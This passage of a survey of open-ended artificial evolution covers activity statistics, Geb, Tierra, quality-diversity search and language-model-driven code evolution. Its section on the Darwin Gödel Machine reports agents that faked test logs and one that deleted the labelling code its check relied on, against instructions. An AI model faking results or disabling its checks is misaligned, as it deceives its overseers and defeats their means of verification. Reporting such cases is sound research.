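A and C each add to new activity once, when they reach 3, while B dies out too early to count. Mean activity rises throughout, even though nothing new appears after step 3.

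### The neutral shadow

Some components last a long time by luck. To measure how long components can last by luck alone, Bedau and colleagues ran a neutral shadow, a copy of the run without selection. When an organism is born in the real run, a randomly chosen shadow organism reproduces, and when one dies, a randomly chosen shadow organism dies too. The mutation rate is the same in both runs, but a genome in the shadow can last only by chance.

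The researchers then compared how common each level of activity was in the two runs. Low activity was more common in the shadow and high activity in the real run, and *a*₀ and *a*₁ went on either side of the point where the two curves crossed. They also subtracted the shadow's activity from that of the real run. The corrected statistics sort long-term evolution into classes:

| Adaptive activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
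|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bounded | Zero | Zero |
| Bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded |
| Unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded |

"Unbounded" here means growing at least in proportion to time over the long run. Total activity would also grow forever if mean activity were unbounded and diversity were bounded, but Bedau and colleagues had never observed this in properly corrected data.

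### Artificial systems against the fossil record

Bedau and colleagues applied the test to Echo, John Holland's model of agents that fight, trade and mate according to strings of letters they carry. When the mutation rate was near its minimum or maximum, Echo showed no more activity than its shadow. At moderate mutation rates, when agents interacted often and needed a fairly large amount of resources to survive, it showed bounded activity. None of the settings produced unbounded activity.

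The fossil record did show unbounded activity. The researchers used two data sets, one covering 7,111 families of organisms and the other 3,358 families of marine animals. In both, diversity kept growing over roughly the last 540 million years, despite mass extinctions. The researchers suspected that no existing artificial system was in the same class. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Bedau had also tested Tierra and found no unbounded activity.

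The comparison with the fossil record was not quite even. Life on Earth has no shadow run, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family successful enough to leave fossils was well adapted. Recent fossils are also easier to find than old ones, which exaggerates the growth in diversity. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley (1999) added that diversity on Earth must have a limit too, if only because the planet has a finite number of atoms. Life on Earth may be far from its limit, while artificial worlds reach theirs quickly.

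Maley also built very simple models to see how little was needed to pass the test. In one, parasites with 32-bit genomes spread across a grid of unchanging hosts, and a parasite did better the more of its bits matched its host's. He judged that this model passed, but wrote that "no one would be satisfied" with it as an example of open-ended evolution. He had supplied all the niches in advance, and nothing that evolved could surprise anyone.

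### Geb

In 2001 Channon announced that his own system, Geb, was the first artificial system to pass the test. He rejected Maley's claims about two models because one had produced less new activity than its shadow, the other had lower mean activity than its shadow, and Maley had examined both only while they were still filling up.

*Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (Channon, 2006) describes Geb in full. Up to 400 agents live on a 20-by-20 grid. Each agent's genome contains rules for growing a small neural network, which takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents. The network can make the agent mate with the agent in front, kill it, turn or move forward. There is no score, so all selection comes from what the agents do to one another.

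In every run, the first agents to dominate turned in circles while killing and mating, and kept one another moving with their signals. "Rebels" then evolved that used the same signals to find these agents, turn towards them and attack. Later agents were too complicated for Channon to analyse.

For the test, he counted the parts of growth rules that agents actually used. Limits on the number of agents and neurons kept diversity bounded, so Geb could pass only if mean activity grew without limit. It did so in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three, the population nearly died out or stopped reproducing.

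Channon then found two weaknesses in the test. The shadow's components gradually become quite different from those in the real run, so it stops being a fair comparison. Mean activity can also rise forever because of a single component that never disappears, like A in the example above.

To fix the first problem, he reset the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 steps. A component gained a point if it survived until the next reset only in the real run and lost one if it survived only in the shadow. To fix the second, he used median activity instead of the mean. Geb passed again, in 15 of 20 runs. Adam Stout and Lee Spector had meanwhile tried to get obviously unlifelike systems to pass the test, but Channon reports that their attempts failed.

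In *The MODES Toolbox*, Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2019) considered the median a great improvement but still not enough. If just over half of a population's components are essential and never change, the median rises indefinitely, even if the rest evolve in no particular direction. Channon's requirement of positive new activity does not rule this out, because bounded systems can also keep producing new components.

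Geb's results show that selection kept preserving new genes for millions of steps, but not what those genes were good for. Channon himself considers this Geb's main weakness. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that the agents kept getting better at anything.

### How complex Tierra's programs became

Another approach is to measure the complexity of the organisms directly. Length is a poor measure because a genome can fill up with junk. Standish (2003), in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, instead asked how many different genomes would produce the same behaviour. In Tierra's language of 32 instructions, the complexity of a program of length *ℓ* is roughly

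*C* = *ℓ* − log₃₂ *ω*

where *ω* is the number of programs of that length that behave identically. If 60 instructions in an 80-instruction program must be exactly right and the other 20 can be anything, then *ω* = 32²⁰ and *C* = 80 − 20 = 60.

Two programs counted as equivalent if they had the same effects in encounters with every other kind of program from the run. Standish could not test all possible variants, so he estimated *ω* from a sample of them, which still took nearly eight years of processor time. He used a run of six billion instructions in which longer programs received proportionally more time. These are some of the 26 kinds of program he found:

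| Length | First appeared (millions of instructions) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (Ray's ancestor) | 0 | 70.0 |
| 45 | 2 | 36.8 |
| 236 | 359 | 63.8 |
| 260 | 3,310 | 35.9 |
| 397 | 3,321 | 34.3 |

Genomes grew to as many as 526 instructions, but none of the 26 kinds was more complex than the ancestor Ray had written by hand.

*The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra* describes a pilot study in which Standish let running time grow slightly more slowly than program length, by setting Ray's slicer power between 0.9 and 1. At 0.96, a program nearly twice as complex as the ancestor appeared within the first 50 million steps. One more program exceeded the ancestor's complexity after 4.1 billion steps, and only simple ones arose after that. A mild penalty for length may therefore help, but it did not keep complexity growing.

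Standish points out that individual organisms may be the wrong level at which to measure complexity. There is little clear evidence that they have become more complex over the past 540 million years, whereas ecosystems clearly have. Nobody yet had a good way to measure an ecosystem's complexity.

### Four measures instead of one verdict

Dolson and colleagues thought that sorting systems into open-ended and not open-ended had been mostly unproductive. Their MODES toolbox measures four properties separately. First it removes recent variants that are about to die out, by keeping only lineages that still have descendants some time later. It then calculates:

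- **Change:** how many of the surviving components were absent at the previous measurement
- **Novelty:** how many have never appeared before
- **Complexity:** how many positions matter in the most complex genome
- **Ecology:** how diverse the components are, using the Shannon index

A population that alternates between two forms scores on change but not on novelty, so these measures would reveal coevolving programs that cycle through the same strategies forever. The measures can also help test what causes novelty. Lisa Soros used an early version of them to study Chromaria, a world of coloured creatures that must find a place matching their own colours before they can reproduce. Each creature that settles changes the colours around it, which creates new places for others to match. When she removed this effect, or either of two other conditions, change and novelty declined.

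### Definitions that disagree

Researchers at a 2015 workshop in York agreed on a loose definition of an open-ended system as one that continually produces new organisms instead of settling into a state in which nothing fundamentally new occurs (Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, 2016, *Open-Ended Evolution*). They separated the observable signs of open-endedness from the mechanisms that might cause it. The two main groups of signs were continuing adaptive novelty and continuing growth in complexity, but participants disagreed about whether the second was necessary. Channon argued against including growth in complexity, because doing so would prevent researchers from asking whether open-ended evolution causes it.

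Alyssa Adams and colleagues proposed a mathematical definition of open-ended evolution in 2017. A finite deterministic system must eventually repeat itself. One with ten on-off cells, for example, has 1,024 possible states, so it must return to an earlier one within 1,024 steps. Under their definition, a part of a larger system is open-ended if it goes longer without repeating than it could in isolation, and if it follows a sequence of states that no fixed rule could produce in an isolated system of its size. They tested cellular automata whose rules changed during the run. Only automata whose rule changes depended partly on their own state remained open-ended as they got larger. This definition can be checked exactly, but it does not require the new states to be useful.

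In 2024 Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined open-endedness relative to an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce next. The output must be novel, meaning that the observer's predictions get worse over time if the observer stops updating the prediction model. It must also be learnable, meaning that seeing more of the history improves the predictions. Television static is not open-ended because it is unpredictable however much of it the observer has seen. A system that has reached a plateau is not open-ended either, because its output is learnable but no longer novel. The same system can therefore be open-ended for a person but not for a better predictor.

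López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) proposed a recent measure, Ω, in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*. They studied networks of switches that normally settle into a repeating cycle. Ω adds up the lengths of the cycles that a network visits, weighted by how long the network stays in each, and is zero if the network only ever settles into one. Like the definition of Adams and colleagues, Ω measures lasting change but not improvement. López-Díaz and colleagues say there is still no full consensus on what open-ended evolution is.

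Researchers agree more about the results. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) says that complexity plateaus in most artificial evolutionary systems.

### Too little computation

The simplest explanation of plateaus is that researchers stopped their runs too soon or used populations that were too small. *The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity* (Crutchfield and van Nimwegen, 1999) describes long periods of stability broken by sudden bursts of change as common in both natural and artificial evolution. A plateau in a short run might therefore just be a stable period before the next burst.

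The best direct evidence comes from *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (Channon, 2019). Channon varied the size of Geb's world and the maximum number of neurons per agent, with 20 runs for each combination. He measured an agent's complexity by counting the different genes it used to grow its neural network. Raising either limit alone soon stopped increasing the complexity of the most complex agents, but raising both together kept increasing it.

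However, complexity grew only with the logarithm of the limits. Each doubling of the limits added the same amount of complexity, so ten such gains would require limits about 1,000 times as high. Channon concluded that matching the complexity of living things in a feasible time would almost certainly require a system that scales better. *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) adds that individual processors have improved only slowly since about 2000, so larger experiments have to run on many processors.

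More computation does not help every system. Larger populations did not get Cicala's programs past the easiest polynomials, whereas mixing between niches did.

### An exhausted environment

Standish reports a common view that Tierra and Avida quickly adapt to a simple environment and then run out of things to adapt to. Avida's organisms became more complex when experimenters rewarded more functions, and Cicala's programs reached higher-degree polynomials when the environment contained them. Soros's results also fit this view, because her creatures kept making new niches for one another.

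Two observations do not fit so well. Avida populations left many of the 77 available rewards unclaimed. Lenski's bacteria have lived in the same simple flasks for more than 60,000 generations, yet Dolson and colleagues report that the bacteria's fitness still fits a curve with no upper limit and that they have evolved new ways of living, such as feeding on other bacteria's waste. A simple environment may therefore matter less if the organisms can change it.

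### Fixed physics and language

Organisms may also be unable to use the opportunities they have. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* traces the limit on diversity in Ecolab, a model ecosystem, to the mutation procedure, which keeps species about as densely connected as before. Evoloops are similarly limited because their genes can only extend or turn an arm.

Iizuka (2026), in *The Stacked Autoencoder Evolution Hypothesis*, suggests that the genomes of Tierra and Avida are too flat, because they are simple lists of instructions in which a mutation makes a small local edit. He proposes that living things also copy themselves through compressed intermediate forms, and that a mutation in one of these could change many traits together. His simulations show that such forms can arise by themselves, but not that they would prevent a plateau.

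Bryson and Ofria's changes to Avida's language let populations perform many more functions, but no experiment has shown that a richer language alone prevents stagnation.

### No new levels of individual

In the history of life, separate cells joined to form animals and plants, and some animals formed colonies. Several speakers at York considered such transitions the most important part of open-ended evolution. Wolfgang Banzhaf argued that each new level multiplies the possible combinations, so in practice novelty need not run out, even though each level is finite.

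Digital systems have rarely made such a transition without help. Tierra's programs evolved to use many processors, but the designer supplied the instruction that created those processors. The evidence that a lack of these transitions causes plateaus is mostly indirect, since it rests on a comparison with life, which has had them.

Evolution might stop even with transitions. Guillaume Beslon pointed out at York that larger individuals live in smaller populations, where beneficial mutations are less likely to spread. Extending this point, David Ackley argued that repeated transitions in a finite world end with a single individual that lives forever.

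### Objectives that mislead

Deceptive scores are another possible cause of plateaus. Kenneth Stanley and colleagues ran Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked. Some images came to resemble things such as a skull or a butterfly. In 2011 Brian Woolley and Stanley tried to evolve these images again by scoring new images on their similarity to the originals, but usually failed. The skull's ancestors had not looked like skulls, so selecting for resemblance would have eliminated them.

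This cannot explain every plateau, because Tierra had no explicit score and still stagnated. It applies mainly to genetic programming and other systems in which an outer loop does the selecting.

### Novelty search

Joel Lehman and Stanley proposed ignoring the objective and selecting whatever behaves differently from what came before. Novelty search scores an individual *x* by its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours in the population and in an archive of past ones:

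*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, *μᵢ*)

where *μ*₁ to *μₖ* are those behaviours. Suppose robots finish at positions 0, 1, 2, 2 and 9 along a corridor, and *k* = 2. The robot at 9 is 7 away from each of its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 7. The one at 1 scores only 1.

In Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's 2011 experiments, simulated robots had to get through a hard maze in which heading straight for the exit led into dead ends. Selecting robots for closeness to the exit solved it in 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search, which selected for new behaviour and ignored the distance to the exit, solved it in 39. Once the easy behaviours had appeared, robots could only do something new by getting farther into the maze.

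The success depended on which behaviour the researchers chose to compare. A robot's final position is a good choice for a maze, where the walls limit the places it can reach. With a broader description of behaviour, the search could find endless differences that did not matter.

### Quality-diversity archives

A quality-diversity archive combines novelty with a score. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune's version, MAP-Elites (2015), works as follows:

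1. The experimenter chooses a few features of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid.
2. The computer picks a program from the archive at random, alters it and runs the result.
3. It finds the grid cell that matches the new program's behaviour.
4. If the cell is empty, or the new program scores higher than the one already there, the new program goes in.
5. The process repeats from step 2.

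Programs in the archive compete only with others that behave similarly, so a poor but unusual program that ordinary selection would discard can survive long enough to become the ancestor of a better one.

Antoine Cully and colleagues used this method in 2015 to evolve ways of walking for a six-legged robot. They classified each gait by how much of the time each leg touched the ground, with five levels per leg, giving 5⁶ or 15,625 cells. Evolution in simulation filled about 13,000 of them. When the researchers damaged a leg on the real robot, it tried gaits from the archive and usually found a working one in under two minutes.

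Those gaits were varied enough that some did not need the damaged leg. But the archive could hold at most 15,625 kinds of gait, and the researchers had decided in advance what counted as a different kind.

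## Language models as the source of mutations

An archive keeps varied parents, but random changes rarely turn them into better programs. Since 2022, researchers have used language models trained on human-written code to propose the changes instead, leaving the rest of the outer loop mostly the same.

### One cycle of the loop

Suppose the task is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that their radii add up to as much as possible. To use AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a person supplies instructions, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is the code that scores each attempt. One cycle then runs as follows, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026):

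1. The system takes some of the better programs from its archive.
2. It puts them into a prompt with the instructions and asks a language model for changed code.
3. It runs the new program, which outputs the centres and radii of 26 circles.
4. The evaluator checks that every circle is inside the square and that none overlap, then adds up the radii.
5. If the packing is valid and scores well, the program joins the archive and can become a parent.

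The edits vary greatly in size. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples ranging from changing a single number to replacing a 14-sided arrangement of points with two heptagons, one inside the other. Random mutation would have to make many coordinated changes to produce the heptagons.

### From walking robots to matrix multiplication

Joel Lehman and colleagues, then at OpenAI, introduced the approach in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). They trained a model on edits that programmers had made to real software and used it to mutate Python programs that built two-dimensional walking robots. Starting from a few handwritten programs and using a MAP-Elites archive, they produced hundreds of thousands of working designs, although the model had not seen this kind of robot in training.

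FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, applied the method to open mathematical problems. It evolved one function inside a human-written program. One problem was to find the largest set of points in an eight-dimensional grid with three values per coordinate such that no three points lie on a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, and the largest previously known set had 496.

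AlphaEvolve can edit whole files of code. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The method taught in school takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that takes seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices in 49.

Such a method can multiply larger matrices by repeatedly dividing them into blocks and treating each block as a single number. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices then takes about *n*^2.79 operations with AlphaEvolve's method (because log₄ 48 ≈ 2.79) and *n*^2.81 with Strassen's. Other methods had already reduced the exponent to about 2.37 for very large matrices.

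AlphaEvolve has also been applied to data centre scheduling, hardware circuits and compiler-generated code, according to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025). It uses the Gemini family of models to generate mutations, and Google reported that one of AlphaEvolve's improvements shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

Google has not released AlphaEvolve's code, but others have built open versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that one open version beat AlphaEvolve's published result for packing 32 circles with each of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini. It also beat that result with a much smaller model, gpt-oss-20B, when given extra time. At least on this problem, success did not depend on Google's models or the details of its system.

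### An agent that rewrites its own code

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves programs that solve a given problem, the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) improves its own code. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical system that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead.

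The system evolves coding agents, each a body of Python code that lets a language model read files, run commands and edit programs. The original agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. In each cycle, the outer loop picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines logs of its attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its own code. The copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

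After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had gained more precise editing tools, and they now made several attempts and chose the best.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with two restricted versions. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so better agents never modified others. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. The other had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made later progress harder. The full system did better than both on each benchmark. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, much as some mutations on the way to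 EQU in Avida were harmful.

The improvements also carried over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used during evolution, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The improvements carried over unevenly between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, while the agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%.

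This is better evidence of compounding improvement than the earlier experiments with evolving operators, because the agents' changes to themselves seem to have helped them make further changes. But the language model never changed, and the agents could not edit the rules for choosing parents and keeping offspring, which people had written. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that newer models need only simpler agent code on current benchmarks, so some of these improvements may lose their value as models get better.

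### Faked test results

Some agents cheated in Sakana AI's project with the University of British Columbia. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the company's account of the project, describes an agent that was supposed to run tests on its code. The language model instead wrote a fake log showing that the tests had run and passed. The log became part of the text the model was working from, and the agent went on as if its changes had passed.

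The researchers tried to evolve a solution to this problem. They marked every genuine tool call with special labels and scored agents higher when the labels did not appear in the model's own text, where they would indicate a faked call. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by methods such as removing fake tool calls from the output. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had deleted the code that added the labels, despite instructions to leave the labels alone, so the check could no longer detect anything.

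Such cheating was more common when the agents could see the checking code, which was hidden from them in this experiment. The researchers caught it by reading the archive, which recorded every change, but the experiment was small and they already knew what to look for.

### Successors of the Darwin Gödel Machine

An agent that scores well may have descendants that score poorly. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which therefore rates an agent partly by how productive all its descendants are. The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task instead of between tasks.

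*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, also from 2026, goes further by making the procedure for modifying agents editable too, and that it produced gains in several domains. This is close to what Schmidhuber proposed in 1987, with a language model in place of his evolved crossover programs.

### The Digital Red Queen

All these systems work towards fixed tests. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) instead used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other in a shared memory. The paper is named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

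A small model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and mutated the programs using a short manual of the Redcode language. At each moment of a battle, the surviving programs split a fixed score equally. If two programs fight and one dies halfway through, they split the score for the first half and the survivor gets all of the score for the second, so it wins by 1.5 to 0.5. A MAP-Elites archive sorted the programs by how many processes they started and how much memory they used.

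The researchers first ran a separate search of 1,000 mutations against each of 294 programs that people had written.

| Source of programs | Human programs defeated |
|---|---|
| One program, written without evolution | 1.7% on average |
| Best of eight programs, written without evolution | 22.1% |
| All the evolved programs together | 89.1% (96.3%, or 283 of 294, with ties) |
| One evolved program | 27.9% on average, with ties |

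The totals for the whole collection overstate how strong the individual evolved programs were, because each human opponent had a search devoted to beating it. The evolved programs were mostly specialists. A typical one lost to nearly three quarters of the human programs, but still did far better than a program the model wrote at its first attempt.

In the main experiment, the researchers evolved a new program in each round to beat the winners of earlier rounds. They ran this from 96 different starting programs and tested the winners on 317 human-written programs that had played no part in their evolution. The winners grew more general over the rounds, beating or tying with a larger share of these opponents. The researchers highlight one program that defeated 80% of them.

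Programs from different runs also developed increasingly similar patterns of wins and losses, although their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The convergence was weak and visible only in averages over many runs. Within each run, behaviour also changed more slowly over time, partly because each new opponent made up a smaller share of the opposition.

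Runs in which each program fought the previous ten winners had 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles than runs in which each fought only the previous winner. Replacing the archive with a single slot for the best program so far made the searches perform significantly worse, especially in later rounds.

Core War lets programs interact in many ways, but in these runs they converged towards one all-round fighting style instead of developing a growing range of strategies.

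### Loss of variety

In the Digital Red Queen, selection may have caused the convergence. Gurkan and colleagues removed selection to see what models do without it. They had models make 300 successive mutations to small programs for moving around a grid, and kept every valid result. They also reduced each program to a skeleton to separate changes in structure from changes in detail. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" becomes "if [test], [action], otherwise [action]". A version that turns right instead of left has the same skeleton.

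A typical chain of model mutations produced about 10 skeletons, while a chain of random mutations produced about 143. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs. The number of skeletons depended heavily on the wording of the request. "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to an average of 140, while "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to 1.7. The number also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a single skeleton in some chains, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225.

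Language models therefore strongly tend to converge, but a good prompt or a different model can reduce this. The programs were also very simple, and the study did not test whether a narrower range of structures would have hurt a search for useful programs.

Pelleriti and colleagues analysed 121 runs of four AlphaEvolve-style systems, in which five models worked on mathematical and programming problems. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share grew over time in 118 of the runs. The models most often adjusted numbers, but structural changes and efficiency improvements were more likely to raise the score.

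Asking a model for several variants at once can help, since it can make them different from one another. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *TurboEvolve*, compared this with separate requests from the same starting point. The combined requests gave 4.85% better results on one mathematical problem, with nearly the same number of programs tested. On circle packing, the first of seven programs in a response improved on its parent 9% of the time, while at least one of the seven did so 33% of the time.

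### Controlling the size of a change

Changing "greater than" to "less than" in a program may reverse everything it does, while a long rewrite may change nothing. In *ELMER*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) trained a model to make small, medium or large changes to a program's behaviour on request. Their programs traded financial contracts, and the distance between two programs, such as a parent and its child, was the share of hours in which they gave different trading signals.

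The model edits a plain-language description of the trading strategy and then translates it into code. Siper and colleagues first trained it on examples of edits labelled with their measured effects. They then gave it pairs of edits to the same program and trained it to prefer the one closer to the requested size of change ("low", "medium" or "high"). The correlation between the requested and actual size of change was 0.31 after the first stage and 0.82 after the second. The correlation was 0.02 for a version trained on labels that were not tied to measured behaviour.

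The researchers also tested how well each source of mutations worked in evolution by running 36 searches of 1,000 programs each. The middle column of the table measures how high the best score was throughout the search, so finding good programs early raises it. The last column gives the average return relative to risk (the Sharpe ratio) on later market data.

| Source of mutations | Search efficiency | Score on later data |
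|---|---|---|
| Model without extra training | −109 | −0.22 |
| Model trained on edits without size labels | 491 | 0.16 |
| Model trained on edits with measured sizes | 528 | 0.48 |
| The same, with preference training | 751 | 0.45 |
| The same, but editing code directly | 693 | 0.30 |
| Random edits of types that people designed | 570 | 0.35 |

Random edits gave a more efficient search than three of the five versions of the model. A language model is therefore not automatically a better source of mutations, at least when the model is small and the language is specialised. Preference training made the search significantly more efficient but did not raise the average score on later data, so some of the gain may have been overfitting to the data used for selection.

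This kind of control addresses a problem seen in Avida, where mutation rates evolved too low under natural selection. But the researchers provided the control by training the model, and during evolution the system picked the size of each change at random.

### Evolution or repeated sampling

These results have two possible explanations. Evolution among programs may have needed only informed mutations to work. Or the model may produce most of the improvement, while the loop only queries it many times and keeps the best answer. If the first explanation is right, the loop should beat repeated requests to the same model that use the same amount of compute.

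Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this with two simple methods in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. Independent sampling asks a model for many programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors and asks for new ones. The table shows how often each method did at least as well as a purpose-built evolutionary system.

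| Tasks | Limit for each task | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems | $20 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | 2 | 6 |
| 10 optimisation problems | 50 programs | 8 | 8 |

Sequential sampling is especially informative because it includes variation and inheritance but almost no selection. Programs that crash leave no descendants, but among those that run, better ones are no more likely to become parents. The method barely meets Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection, yet it matched or beat the evolutionary systems on 20 of 29 tasks.

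The comparison is limited because the evolutionary system had only one run on each mathematical problem and the budgets were small. One of the problems asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, while both sampling methods reached only 438 and the purpose-built system 402. Sampling on a small budget therefore cannot reproduce every result, but selection may not explain the gap, because AlphaEvolve probably also had a much larger budget and more expert advice in its prompts.

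The histories of successful programs also suggest that little evolution takes place. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the best program was typically only four to six generations from the starting program, whereas Avida lineages went through 51 to 721 steps before evolving EQU. Late improvements often changed only a program's numerical settings. The researchers took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned these settings with a standard method that needed only 24 tests. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program equalled or beat the run's final result.

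Yang and colleagues found that the design of the loop can still matter. With the same models and spending, their system did better than three other evolutionary systems on 15 of 16 combinations of task and model. But they did not compare it with simple sampling, and much of its advantage came from getting more varied proposals from each request.

The second reading fits most of this evidence better, especially for the kinds of mathematical and programming problems that models already handle well. Selection probably contributes more when the model's first attempts are poor. Redcode is rare in training data, and the model's first programs for Core War beat almost none of their opponents. The searches improved greatly on them, and did worse without the archive. But the searches and the eight unevolved programs they were compared with used very different amounts of compute, so even there, nobody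 has measured how much repeated sampling would have achieved.

### Dependence on the evaluator

On either reading, the loop can improve only what its evaluator measures. The loop works well for circle packing, where a few lines of code can check an answer exactly. Other goals are harder to specify. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

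A noisy evaluator can mislead a search even if no program exploits its flaws. Gideoni and colleagues tested systems that design procedures for getting a model to answer competition mathematics questions. The systems scored each procedure on so few answers that they often picked procedures that had scored well by chance. On new questions, all the procedures the systems found did worse than asking the model each question several times and taking the most common answer.

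Programs can also overfit to their tests. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs from programming contests on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems examined. On one problem, a program's public score rose while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points.

Changing what the evaluator accepts can improve results more than further searching under the same rules. One of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems is to make a certain number as small as possible. AlphaEvolve and every method that Gideoni and colleagues tried lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions. With the same $20 budget, both the evolutionary system and the simple sampling methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large.

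## Biological evolution as proof that blind search can reach intelligence

Evolving programs have levelled off far short of general intelligence, but evolution among animals produced human beings. Some philosophers and engineers have concluded that programs could get there too if computers were fast enough. The argument goes:

1. An unguided process produced human intelligence.
2. Computers can run a process of the same kind.
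3. So evolution among programs can produce general intelligence, given enough computation.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early version of the argument in 1976. He compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects achieved long before people did, and thought that nature's examples should give engineers "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers similarly argued that evolution produced human intelligence without miracles, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably do it before long.

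In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguished two arguments. The argument from problem difficulty holds that if a blind process could find intelligence, the problem cannot be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by their own methods. The argument from evolutionary algorithms holds that engineers could repeat the search by running as much selection on computers as nature ran on Earth. Only the second supports using evolution to produce programs. Both assume that the evolution of intelligence was not a freak event, and the second also requires enormous computing power.

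### How much computation evolution used

Most estimates count only the activity of nervous systems. Shulman and Bostrom justify this by arguing that engineers can skip much of what evolution had to do first. Computers run on electricity, for example, so nobody has to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell.

Shulman and Bostrom start with the world's 10¹⁹ insects and give each one 10⁵ neurons, as many as a fruit fly. That makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they raise to 10²⁵ to cover all other animals. Simulating a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second with a very simple model and about 1.2 million with an electrically realistic one. More detailed models could need up to 10,000 times as many as that, and more abstract ones a thousandth of the simple figure. To fit a billion years of this activity into one year, they conclude, a computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations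 per second. (Multiplying their own figures gives about 10³⁴ at the low end, so 10³¹ looks too small by a factor of a thousand.)

The other well-known estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution, would become affordable. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes her calculation, in which she assumed that the average ancestor was tiny and did about as much computing as a nematode worm.

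| | Shulman and Bostrom | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Animals alive at a time | 10¹⁹ insects, plus others | 10²¹ |
| Typical nervous system | A fruit fly's | A nematode's, at 10⁴ operations per second |
| All animals, operations per second | 10²² to 10³⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Duration | A billion years | A billion years, or about 10¹⁶ seconds |
| Total operations | About 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ | About 10⁴¹ |

The totals in the first column are converted from Shulman and Bostrom's one-year rates so that the two estimates can be compared. The range in that column is huge because it is uncertain how closely a simulation would have to imitate real neurons. Cotra gave her figure a weight of only 10% in her forecast, where it serves as a soft upper limit on what engineers would need.

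### What the estimates leave out

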